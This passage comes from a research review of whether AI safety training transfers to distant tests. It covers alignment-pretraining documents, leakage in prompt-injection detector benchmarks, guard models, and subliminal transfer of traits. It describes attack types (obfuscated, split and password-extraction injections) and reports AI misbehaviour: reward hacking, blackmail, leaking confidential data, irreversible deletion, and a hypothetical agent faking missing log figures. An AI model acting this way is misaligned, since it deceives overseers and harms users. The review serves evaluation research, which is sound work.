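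Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) produced the documents for *Alignment Pretraining*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles, blog posts and similar sources about AI safety. For each of those 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

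Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs to a small model's pretraining data cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. That gives *G* = 0.80 and *G* = 0.85, so the gain did not shrink. The model may have learned a fairly general lesson, or the textbook questions may have been hardly further from the training documents, since they had the same format, the same author and much the same subject as the article questions. A commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* post on LessWrong guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions.

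OpenAI was able to test this further from the training data. It made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. It left out safety training because that might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

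| Tests, from near to far | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Article questions, which seeded the documents | Clear differences: the model that read about good AIs did best and the one that read about bad AIs did worst |
| Textbook questions | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests, including deception, blackmail and removing safety checks | Both document-trained models did at least as well as the third, with little consistent difference between them |
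| Agentic tests of covert rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference between the three models on average |

In the chat results, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did as well as or better than the model trained without such documents. But training on documents about badly behaved AIs helped about as much, and on one benchmark it helped more. Without that run, the results would have looked like modest transfer of good conduct. OpenAI suggests that documents on this subject may make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. Kutasov and colleagues compared their document-trained models with models that had skipped the documents, so that comparison does not rule out the same explanation for some of their gain.

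OpenAI presents these as preliminary results for one kind of document and one model. It also did not control for evaluation awareness, which could have affected any of the scores.

### Why do the two laboratories' results differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from how the laboratories classify their tests. OpenAI counts blackmail as a chat test, while Kutasov and colleagues count it as agentic. The two studies' blackmail results agree in direction. OpenAI's model that read about good AIs did better than the one that read about bad AIs, and clearly better than the one that read neither.

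OpenAI's null result comes from other tests. In the impossible coding tasks, an agent can pass only by reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Kutasov and colleagues expressly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. So OpenAI's result on these tasks doesn't contradict them, but it counts against the broader claim that documents about good AIs make agents behave well in general.

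Several other things differ between the two document studies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of the constitution, and varied stories about admirable AIs | Fictional cases built around particular test questions |
| Quantity | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Generic chat data, followed in some runs by reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training |
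| Comparison | A model without the documents | A model without the documents, and one with documents about bad AIs |
| Most distant tests | Honeypots and a broad automated audit | Covert rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks |

Quantity is unlikely to explain the difference, because the amounts are so similar. Later training is a more likely explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents survived reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's environments rewarded correct answers.

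**Later training.** In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a model on documents saying that such AIs follow a charter when choosing a crew, even if another crew would be cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and price conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured price over the charter, while keeping the documents the same, reduced this to 13%.

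The method of later training also mattered. In a version of the experiment with another model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. This fits the idea that OpenAI's reasoning training eroded the effect of its documents. Still, assigning crews is very different from honeypots, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

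They also measured distance within the charter. The documents covered all seven of its clauses, but the fine-tuning examples used only five. When the examples clearly favoured the charter, the model learned those five almost perfectly whether or not it had read the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, which is still far from reliable. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, compliance with rules that the fine-tuning hadn't demonstrated fell during fine-tuning.

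Asking a model about its values is a test very close to the training documents, and the answers can be misleading about how the model will act. In chat, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it about equally. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that document training convinced a model, even under hostile questioning, that reward hacking is compatible with being a good AI, but the model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues did find that models which remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, but the other two results suggest that a developer can't count on that link in every pipeline.

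**Other kinds of training.** Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, found broad transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, so the contrast is not simply between Anthropic and OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. It also improved on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

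Sixteen of those tests used real conversations from OpenAI's products and showed an average gain of 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 for the other 37. The gain was therefore about 20 points on the test nearest the training data, 11.5 on the independent ones and 3.6 on those closest to actual use. These figures give only a rough idea of how the benefit declines with distance from the training data, because the tests differ in scale and room for improvement.

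Two controls make the result more convincing. In one, the model received the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and showed no significant improvement on ten alignment and health tests. The subject matter of the conversations alone therefore didn't produce the gains, whereas it may have in OpenAI's midtraining study. In the other control, all the new conversations concerned health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This rise shows that some safety training can improve behaviour on such tasks, even though OpenAI's documents had no clear effect on agentic tests that included them.

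The trained model also refused more often than the comparison model (23.9% against 13.2% of responses on the alignment tests), which complicates the result. When Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

A third laboratory has reproduced part of Anthropic's result. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which it gives difficult advice. They chose four tests and stated how each departs from the training data, for example by adding tools, several turns of conversation or an auditor that adapts its pressure. Fine-tuning on the advice helped on all four tests. Midtraining on documents helped on most, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Those failures make it more plausible that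 two competent laboratories could try document training and get different results.

Google DeepMind also noticed that a test far from the training data can exaggerate safety. The synthetic data contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. A model that can no longer call a tool may produce a false reason for not calling it, and the test can count this as a principled refusal.

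Anthropic and OpenAI used different underlying models, documents, later training and tests, so comparing their published scores cannot separate the effects of these differences. To do that, someone would have to train one base model separately on each laboratory's documents, follow each set with both kinds of later training, and run every version on all the tests.

Distance from the training data is also hard to compare across studies because each team ranks its tests by judgement. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that tests which look very different may depend on the same tendency. For example, deceiving a user and cheating on a coding task may both reflect a lack of honesty. If so, a test of one is closer to training data on the other than it appears.

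*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to measure how far test prompts are from the training data. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Before the harmful training, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts and a range of test prompts, then calculated how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. The further away a test prompt was, the less likely the model was to misbehave on it after training. A developer can calculate this distance before seeing any test results. It has not yet been shown that good behaviour spreads in the same way, or that the measure works for an agent's long transcripts as well as for single prompts.

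## How do shared templates leak into a test, and do overlap checks catch them?

If all the cases are generated from a few templates and then split at random into training and test sets, most test cases will be near copies of training cases, with the same fixed text and order of events but different names and figures. This template leakage inflates a safety score if the agent can do well by recognising the template.

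If cases are split at random, a test case is very likely to have a sibling (another case from the same template) in the training set. Suppose a template yields *m* instances and each goes into the test set independently with probability *q*. The chance that a given test case has no sibling in training is *q*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. With a tenth of the cases in the test set and five instances per template, that chance is one in 10,000.

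### A detector with a perfect score

The clearest measurements come from detectors of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the text an AI system reads to make the system obey the attacker. A detector labels each prompt as malicious or benign. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts to train and test a detector. Of these, 3,433 combine one of 12 task templates, such as summarising or drafting a reply, with one of 48 short documents about everyday subjects like invoices or the weather. Each also contains one added instruction, either an attack or a harmless request.

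Akhi guarded against two shortcuts, position and keywords. Attacks and harmless requests both appear inside the document and after it, so a rule based on position alone is right only 54.4% of the time on these prompts. Some harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" and "override".

The prompts still shared templates, though. In each of three training runs, the detector trained on 90% of a pool of these prompts and then classified every prompt in the remaining 10% correctly. Of those test prompts, 70.1% began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

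For a second split, Akhi used new documents, attack wordings and harmless requests in the test, and kept three types of attack out of training: obfuscation (such as encoded or reversed text), payload splitting (an instruction in two pieces for the model to reassemble) and attacks in languages other than English. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored.

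Most of the 25-point difference came from unfamiliar kinds of attack rather than memorised templates. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector still found every attack of the familiar types, even with new documents and new wordings. All the attacks it missed were of the withheld types. It found 88.1% of the split attacks but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. The random split could not have revealed this weakness, because a detector that recognised only the familiar attacks would score just as well on it as one that recognised malicious intent in any form.

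A few training examples were enough to make an unfamiliar type of attack familiar. Akhi added 24 obfuscated and split attacks, 5% of the total, to the training set and tested on the rest together with the harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a fourfold increase in the other training data nor a larger model made a consistent difference. A developer who found 24 such attacks among thousands of training examples might dismiss them as too few to matter.

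The 24 examples could have helped simply because they came from the same templates as the test. Obfuscated attacks, for instance, all combine one of six opening phrases with one of five encodings. To check, Akhi drew the 24 examples from only some of the phrases, encodings and split-attack components, then tested only on attacks that used none of them. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector found every attack.

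The detector had learned a general rule, that encoded text is an attack whatever its content. Akhi wrote prompts in further encodings and gave half of them harmless content. Before the 24 examples, the detector classified 92.0% of the harmless encoded prompts correctly, and afterwards only 9.3%.

Keeping the templates apart ruled out one shortcut but left a broader one, which was to treat any encoded prompt as harmful. The template-disjoint test could not detect this because none of its harmless prompts were encoded. A safety test for agents has the same weakness if the tempting situation always calls for the same response. The test for Tern, the agent that pauses a temperature logger, could usefully include a log with a gap from scheduled maintenance, where there is no error to confess.

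Akhi also ran three published detectors on the second split. The best of them, ProtectAI v2, scored 93.6%, compared with 75.5% for the detector trained on the new dataset. That score doesn't measure how ProtectAI v2 handles unseen types of attack, because only the new detector's training data had left those types out. ProtectAI v2 detected all 300 obfuscated attacks, and Akhi suggests that ProtectAI v2's training data covered more types.

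ProtectAI v2 did much worse on other material. It found 36.7% of the attacks in a public dataset written by people, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that it found only 8% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and tool results.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's main experiment deals with leakage between prompts from the same source, even when no two share an obvious template. It pools 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The detectors are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

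The score is the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the pooled prompts into five parts, trains the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996.

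Fomin then held out one dataset at a time. If 𝒟 = {*D*<sub>1</sub>, …, *D<sub>K</sub>*} is the collection of datasets, the leave-one-dataset-out score for dataset *i* is

LODO<sub>*i*</sub> = *M*(*f*<sub>𝒟 \ *D<sub>i</sub>*</sub>, *D<sub>i</sub>*)

where *f*<sub>𝒟 \ *D<sub>i</sub>*</sub> is a detector trained on every dataset except *D<sub>i</sub>*, and *M* is the measure of performance on *D<sub>i</sub>*. Pooling the predictions from all the rounds gives an AUC of 0.912. In other words, the detector puts a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 88 of 1,000 pairs instead of 4. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The official test sets that accompany six of the datasets gave no warning of this. They come from the same sources as the training prompts, and the AUC on them was 0.997.

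One likely reason is that the sources are easy to tell apart. A second classifier, which Fomin trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a detector can label prompts from these eleven correctly just by recognising their source. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, is an extreme case because all its prompts are malicious and begin with the same system message about guarding the password. The detector's accuracy on Mosscap's test set was 99.5% when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not.

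This doesn't prove that recognising the source caused the whole gap. The gap averaged 12.5 points even on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts. When Fomin removed the 14 features that seemed most tied to particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack. Without Mosscap, the training data has no collection of password-extraction attempts, so part of that 20-point fall may reflect an unfamiliar task.

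The result also depends on what counts as one dataset. Fomin merged Mosscap with a smaller collection, Gandalf, because both use the same system message. Otherwise the detector could have been trained on that message in one collection and tested on it in the other. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of openly harmful requests, separate. The detector's accuracy on these requests was 71.1% when one of the two collections remained in the training data, and 44.6% when Fomin removed the whole category. Removing the whole category made less difference for other types of prompt. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), accuracy fell by only one point.

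### From detectors to agents

Both studies concern detectors, which give a text one of two labels. An agent chooses among many actions over many steps, so we can infer little about agents from the size of these gaps. Training on near copies of a test also doesn't guarantee a good score, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their first set of synthetic honeypots.

The weakness of random splits carries over to agents, because it depends on how the developer generated and divided the cases, not on the kind of model that learns from them. The problem of datasets with only one right answer also carries over: if every honeypot from a template calls for the agent to own up, any feature that identifies the template also identifies the safe action.

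In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out worked answers, which is closer to how developers train agents. They fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on both halves. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the half it had trained on and the half it had not. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the training half and 6.5 on the other.

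The improvement mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization. The comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on the related benchmark, which may be too hard for it. Still, a developer who had split MuSR at random could have reported a 20-point gain on questions absent from training, and readers might have mistaken that for better reasoning.

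Some developers of agent defences already split their data by task template. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that finds the steps at which an attacker has hijacked an agent. Its corpus of 12,536 agent transcripts comes with two splits, one of which confines each task template to the training, validation or test set. The developers used that split for all their experiments because reused templates are the main source of repetition in the corpus.

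### Checks for shared wording and meaning

Other developers split their data differently and then check whether the training and test sets overlap. Three recent papers do this for guard models, which review an agent's planned actions and can block or correct them.

The oldest kind of check counts shared *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, as the developers of *SafeMCP* did. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one on the training data for Tri-Guard, a guard model that tells an agent to proceed, revise its plan or refuse. They compared the data with six groups of texts from two agent safety benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm, using runs of one to thirteen words. The overlap was considerable for very short runs, which are mostly common English, and 0% for runs of ten and thirteen words. They conclude that their results "reflect generalization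 rather than memorization".

The overlap check supports a weaker conclusion than that, because GPT-5.4 had rewritten many of the source tasks into longer ones before training. Rewriting breaks up long runs of words even when the content stays the same, so one would expect low overlap anyway. The check's six groups also cover the tasks and tools but leave out the fixed wording around each attack. In the ASB tests, every injected attack comes in one of two such wrappers, and the second only adds a line to the first saying that the task is complete. Tri-Guard's training data also contains injected attacks, with wrappers from another benchmark. If those wrappers are similar to ASB's, the guard may partly be recognising them, and the published overlap figures cannot rule this out.

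A second kind of check uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector *e*(*x*), a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It equals 1 when the directions are identical. For each test case *x*, the researcher looks for the nearest case in the training set *A* and records

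*s*(*x*) = max<sub>*z* ∈ *A*</sub> cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*z*))

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the average of *s*(*x*) over the test set and the share of test cases with *s*(*x*) below 0.9, which it regards as free of leakage. The paper calls this criterion strict because earlier work typically counted only a similarity of 1 as leakage. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same embedding model and reports the same statistics.

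| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Training data with tasks and tools from ASB and AgentHarm | No shared runs of 10 or 13 words |
| Mou and colleagues | Instructions from three ASB domains (training) and seven others (test) | Average similarity 0.807; 99.99% of test cases below 0.9, 41% below 0.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Training instructions with those of five benchmarks | At least 99.7% of test cases below 0.9 on every benchmark |
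| Zheng and colleagues | Tool descriptions in the reinforcement learning data with those in the benchmark R-Judge | 71.3% of test cases below 0.9 |

In the second row, nearly every test case passes at a threshold of 0.9, but most fail at 0.8. Mou and colleagues also point out that training cases resemble one another far more than they resemble test cases. This is weak evidence against overlap, because their cases are single steps from longer transcripts, so many training cases presumably share the same instruction.

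ASB's ten domains include law, medicine and autonomous driving, so a guard model trained on three of them meets new subjects in the other seven. But the cases in every domain are built the same way. Each domain has five ordinary tasks and forty attack tools, and the kind of tool the agent calls determines the correct label for a step. About half of the attack tools have names and descriptions that make their purpose obvious. A guard could learn these conventions in three domains and apply them in the rest.

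The results are consistent with this. When uncertain steps count as unsafe, the guard model from *ToolSafe* beats the next best model by 29 percentage points of accuracy on the seven ASB domains, which come from the same source as some of its training data. Its lead is 12 points on AgentDojo and 3 on AgentHarm, neither of which contributed to its training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rival models differ in how well they perform on each benchmark.

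Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores cannot show whether an overlap helps a model, so they tested it. They removed the 186 of their 3,000 fine-tuning examples that had a tool whose description was more than 0.9 similar to that of a benchmark tool, then retrained the guard model. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so those examples were evidently not responsible for the good scores. This is much better evidence than a similarity table because it measures how the overlap affects the guard. However, the test covers only tools above the similarity threshold, and examples with a familiar plot but different tools stayed in the training data.

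In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained the guard on two sources of risk (malicious requests from users and instructions planted in the environment) and tested it on six others. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model and 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight sources. The learning extended to new sources of risk, but they had based their data generator's list of risks on *ATBench*, the benchmark that supplied the test, so training and test followed the same overall scheme.

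### The same plot in different words

None of these checks compares plots. An invented pair of scenarios shows how much they can miss. The first could be in the training set:

> You are Tern, an agent at Coldwell Vaccines. The monthly temperature report is due at five o'clock. Four hours of readings are missing because you paused the logger. You can edit the log before the quality manager sees it.

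The second could be in the test:

> Our choir's treasurer relies on Wren to tally ticket money. The accounts close at nine tonight, but Saturday's takings never arrived because Wren had switched off the till feed. Nobody has opened the spreadsheet yet, and its cells accept typed figures.

In both cases, an agent has switched off a source of data, leaving a gap in a record that it can fill with invented figures before anyone looks. An agent that has learned only to report gaps in records would behave well in both.

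The two texts share only the words "at" and "the", and no two consecutive words, so the pair would pass the word check even if it looked for runs of two words instead of the usual ten or thirteen. Their cosine similarity depends on the embedding model, but it is very unlikely to reach 0.9. In *ToolSafe*, almost no instruction was that similar to its nearest neighbour in training, even though many came from the same benchmark and followed the same pattern. If the tools were described differently, the pair would pass the tool check as well. A generator model can write thousands of pairs like this one, and it may add its own patterns to both the training and test texts.

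Overlap checks can also miss reworded test items in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item but could teach a model everything it needs to solve that item. They searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, then applied the filters that several AI developers use to remove test material from training data. On CodeForces, a set of competition problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates, and a standard 13-gram overlap check removed 6.1%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, every filter removed less than 0.3%.

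Spiesberger and colleagues' figures also suggest that a threshold of 0.9 is too lenient, at least for code. Among pairs of programming problems with a cosine similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates. These figures can't be applied directly to agent scenarios, because they come from a different embedding model and a different kind of text. A threshold needs to be calibrated on pairs that people have labelled, and the three papers on guard models do not report doing this.

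High similarity does not always mean leakage. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the texts nearest to MuSR in its training data barely changed its MuSR score. None of those texts were duplicates, so similarity of subject alone did not help. But their highest similarity was only around 0.4, and closer texts might have had more effect.

Overlap checks are still worth running, because test material is sometimes copied outright into training data. Olmo 3's developers had a procedure for removing test material, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the model's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed the error. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found evidence or a strong likelihood of data leakage in more than 20% of them. When they added 20% of a test set to the fine-tuning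 data, the F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

Finding no shared *n*-grams is evidence only against copying, but if a nearest-neighbour search finds no close matches either, light paraphrases of the same instruction are also unlikely. Similarity scores can also show roughly which tests are further from the training data. AgentDojo's instructions have an average similarity of 0.73 to the ASB part of the training data in *ToolSafe* and 0.78 to the rest. The instructions from ASB's seven test domains average 0.81 to the ASB part.

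To find shared plots, a developer can select pairs by similarity score and have a person or a language model compare them. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for programming problems, using a model to judge whether each pair was a duplicate. On hand-labelled pairs, the model wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that matched only partially. For safety scenarios, the judge could check whether one simple rule, such as "report any gap in a record", would produce the right behaviour in both cases. That comparison would flag Tern and Wren if the search selected them, but it might not, because they share so little wording. A developer who records each case's plot when generating it can find such pairs without a search, and can then assign whole scenario families to training or to testing.

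## Does it matter which model wrote the training and test scenarios?

A developer can keep whole scenario families out of training and still use one generator model, G, to write both the training and test scenarios. This could affect a transfer claim in three ways. G may build scenarios in a recognisable way, such as always including a kindly manager, and the agent may learn to respond to that pattern. If G also writes the agent's side of the training transcripts, the agent may pick up habits from G that are unrelated to the principle. And if G or a closely related model judges the test, it may score an agent too generously for having learned to write like G.

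A habit the agent inherits from the model that wrote its training data can change how it behaves everywhere, whereas test scenarios in a familiar style or a lenient judge can raise its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

### What an agent picks up from the writer of its transcripts

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of about 1,000 tool-use transcripts and then ran it on the agentic misalignment tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the transcripts. The instructions for one set required the agent to find something blocking its task and clear it with a system command. In one transcript, an agent analysing students' coursework finds a printer-monitoring service using the processor and lowers the service's priority.

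Dixit then made a second set by having Gemini delete the harmful steps. Gemini wrote a third set without being instructed to include a conflict, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fourth from the same instructions and tasks. ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset, served as a control. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the model leaked confidential information.

| Training transcripts | Writer | Leaking rate |
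|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | Public dataset | 7.3% |
| With harmful steps | Gemini | 24.9% |
| Same transcripts, harmful steps deleted | Gemini | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start | Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start | Claude | 11.0% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference, so something in the rest of the transcripts must have encouraged leaking. Dixit thinks the tendency is spread throughout each transcript. The tool list in the system message may also be a more specific cause. The filter's instructions left that message unchanged, so it still listed every tool, including the ones for checking resources and permissions that the original instructions had asked for. An automated check found no suspicious tool names, but nobody has tested whether the tool lists matter.

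The last two rows compare generator models most directly, since only the writer differed. The 95% confidence intervals, 13.2–17.8% for Gemini's transcripts and 9.0–13.1% for Claude's, almost overlap. They also cover only the variation between runs of a single test prompt, so a different prompt, training run or base model could change the gap. The effect was also narrow, since blackmail never exceeded 2.6% with any training set and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

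Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's traits can pass to another model through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning. This happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

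Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> alone and learns a small correction to them:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* limits how complex the correction *BA* can be, and *α* sets its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the test and training system messages differed. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training system message and in 12.9% with no system message, compared with 8.9% before training.

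Dixit also used LoRA, so a developer who trains all of a model's weights may see a smaller effect. But Dixit's models leaked in a scenario with its own system message, which suggests their behaviour has a different or additional cause.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same phenomenon in agents. They trained a Llama model to prefer deleting things, had it write plans for tasks that don't call for deletion, and discarded every plan containing a word like "remove" or "purge". They trained student models on the remaining plans, then gave the students tasks in which deletion was one of several options. When the tools actually ran, 33.9% of the students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

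A simple word-count classifier could perfectly distinguish the biased teacher's plans from the original model's, partly because the teacher's were much shorter. As a control, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletion. Its plans had the same clipped style, yet only 11.2% of its students' runs ended in destruction. Style alone therefore can't explain why the biased teacher's students tended to delete.

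In a single-step version of the test, three students trained with the same procedure chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of cases. If Dixit's training runs varied even a fraction as much, the 4.5-point gap between Gemini's and Claude's transcripts could be due to chance.

Dang and colleagues deliberately gave their teacher model its bad habit, so their figures are weak evidence of how much an ordinary generator model passes on. Good habits might pass on in the same way. An agent trained on a careful model's transcripts could become more careful even if it learned nothing from the principle in them. The improvement would be real, but the developer would be wrong to credit the principle and might lose the improvement by switching to another generator.

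### Do models do better on tests their relatives wrote?

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark in which an agent searches an office worker's emails, calendar and documents for a problem nobody has pointed out, then chooses an action to fix it. Three models each wrote 53 cases, and GPT-5 was tested on all of them. Retrieval F1 measures how well GPT-5 found the relevant documents.

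| Writer of the cases | GPT-5's retrieval F1 | GPT-5's end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

Pasternak and colleagues conclude that a model can leave patterns in the scenarios it writes that related models exploit. But Claude may have written harder cases, with the evidence better hidden among the irrelevant documents. The comparison included only GPT-5, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If Claude models also had trouble with Claude's cases, difficulty would be the better explanation.

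The end-to-end results also show no clear split by model family. GPT-5 did almost as badly on GPT-5-mini's cases as on Claude's, with a difference equivalent to two cases out of 53. On the full benchmark, which GPT-4.1 mostly wrote, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both had a 40% success rate.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, were able to separate difficulty from family. Their benchmark has 1,800 code-completion tasks, about 600 each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They ran nine models on all the tasks and fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

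logit Pr(pass) = *a<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>g</sub>* + *c* + *s* · *F<sub>mg</sub>*

Here *a<sub>m</sub>* is the skill of model *m*, *b<sub>g</sub>* is how easy generator *g*'s tasks are, and *c* accounts for the programming language, kind of task and length. *F<sub>mg</sub>* is 1 if the model and the generator come from the same family and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *s* measures any advantage models have on tasks from a generator in their own family, after accounting for skill and difficulty. It was small and not statistically significant. The nine models also ranked similarly on each of the three generators' tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91.

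DevBench is better designed to detect family advantage, but its tasks may limit that advantage. Hidden checks on the running code determine whether an answer passes. People also reviewed every task, and they most often rejected tasks for being too simple or "textbook-perfect", which may have removed some patterns typical of the generators. Kumarappan and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every generator effect. Neither benchmark involved training an agent on a generator's data, so an agent trained on thousands of G's scenarios might still have an advantage on G's tests.

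Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, did find that models do better on tests they wrote themselves, after allowing for difficulty. Seven models wrote tests and took both their own and one another's. To make the tests comparable, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. The models' ratios were on average 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests and 0.058 higher on their own tests of language understanding.

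Most of this advantage (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding) came from errors in the answer key. A model that gets an answer wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and its wrong answer then matches the key. Wording accounted for only 15% of the advantage in mathematics and 9% in language understanding.

The equivalent in a safety test is a mistaken idea of safe behaviour. Suppose G thinks it is acceptable for Tern to fill the gap in the temperature log with estimates as long as a footnote mentions it. G could then write training transcripts in which Tern does this and a test whose criteria allow it. The trained agent would pass. Rewording the scenarios would not expose the mistake, so someone would have to check the criteria.

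Testing on data written by a different model doesn't always hurt performance. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, trained only on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the errors instead, the F1 score on one of the three tasks changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average, and the changes on the other two were mostly within 0.05. But the types of error and the procedure for inserting them stayed the same, so the result shows only that the detectors weren't relying heavily on Qwen's style.

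### When the judge is related to the generator

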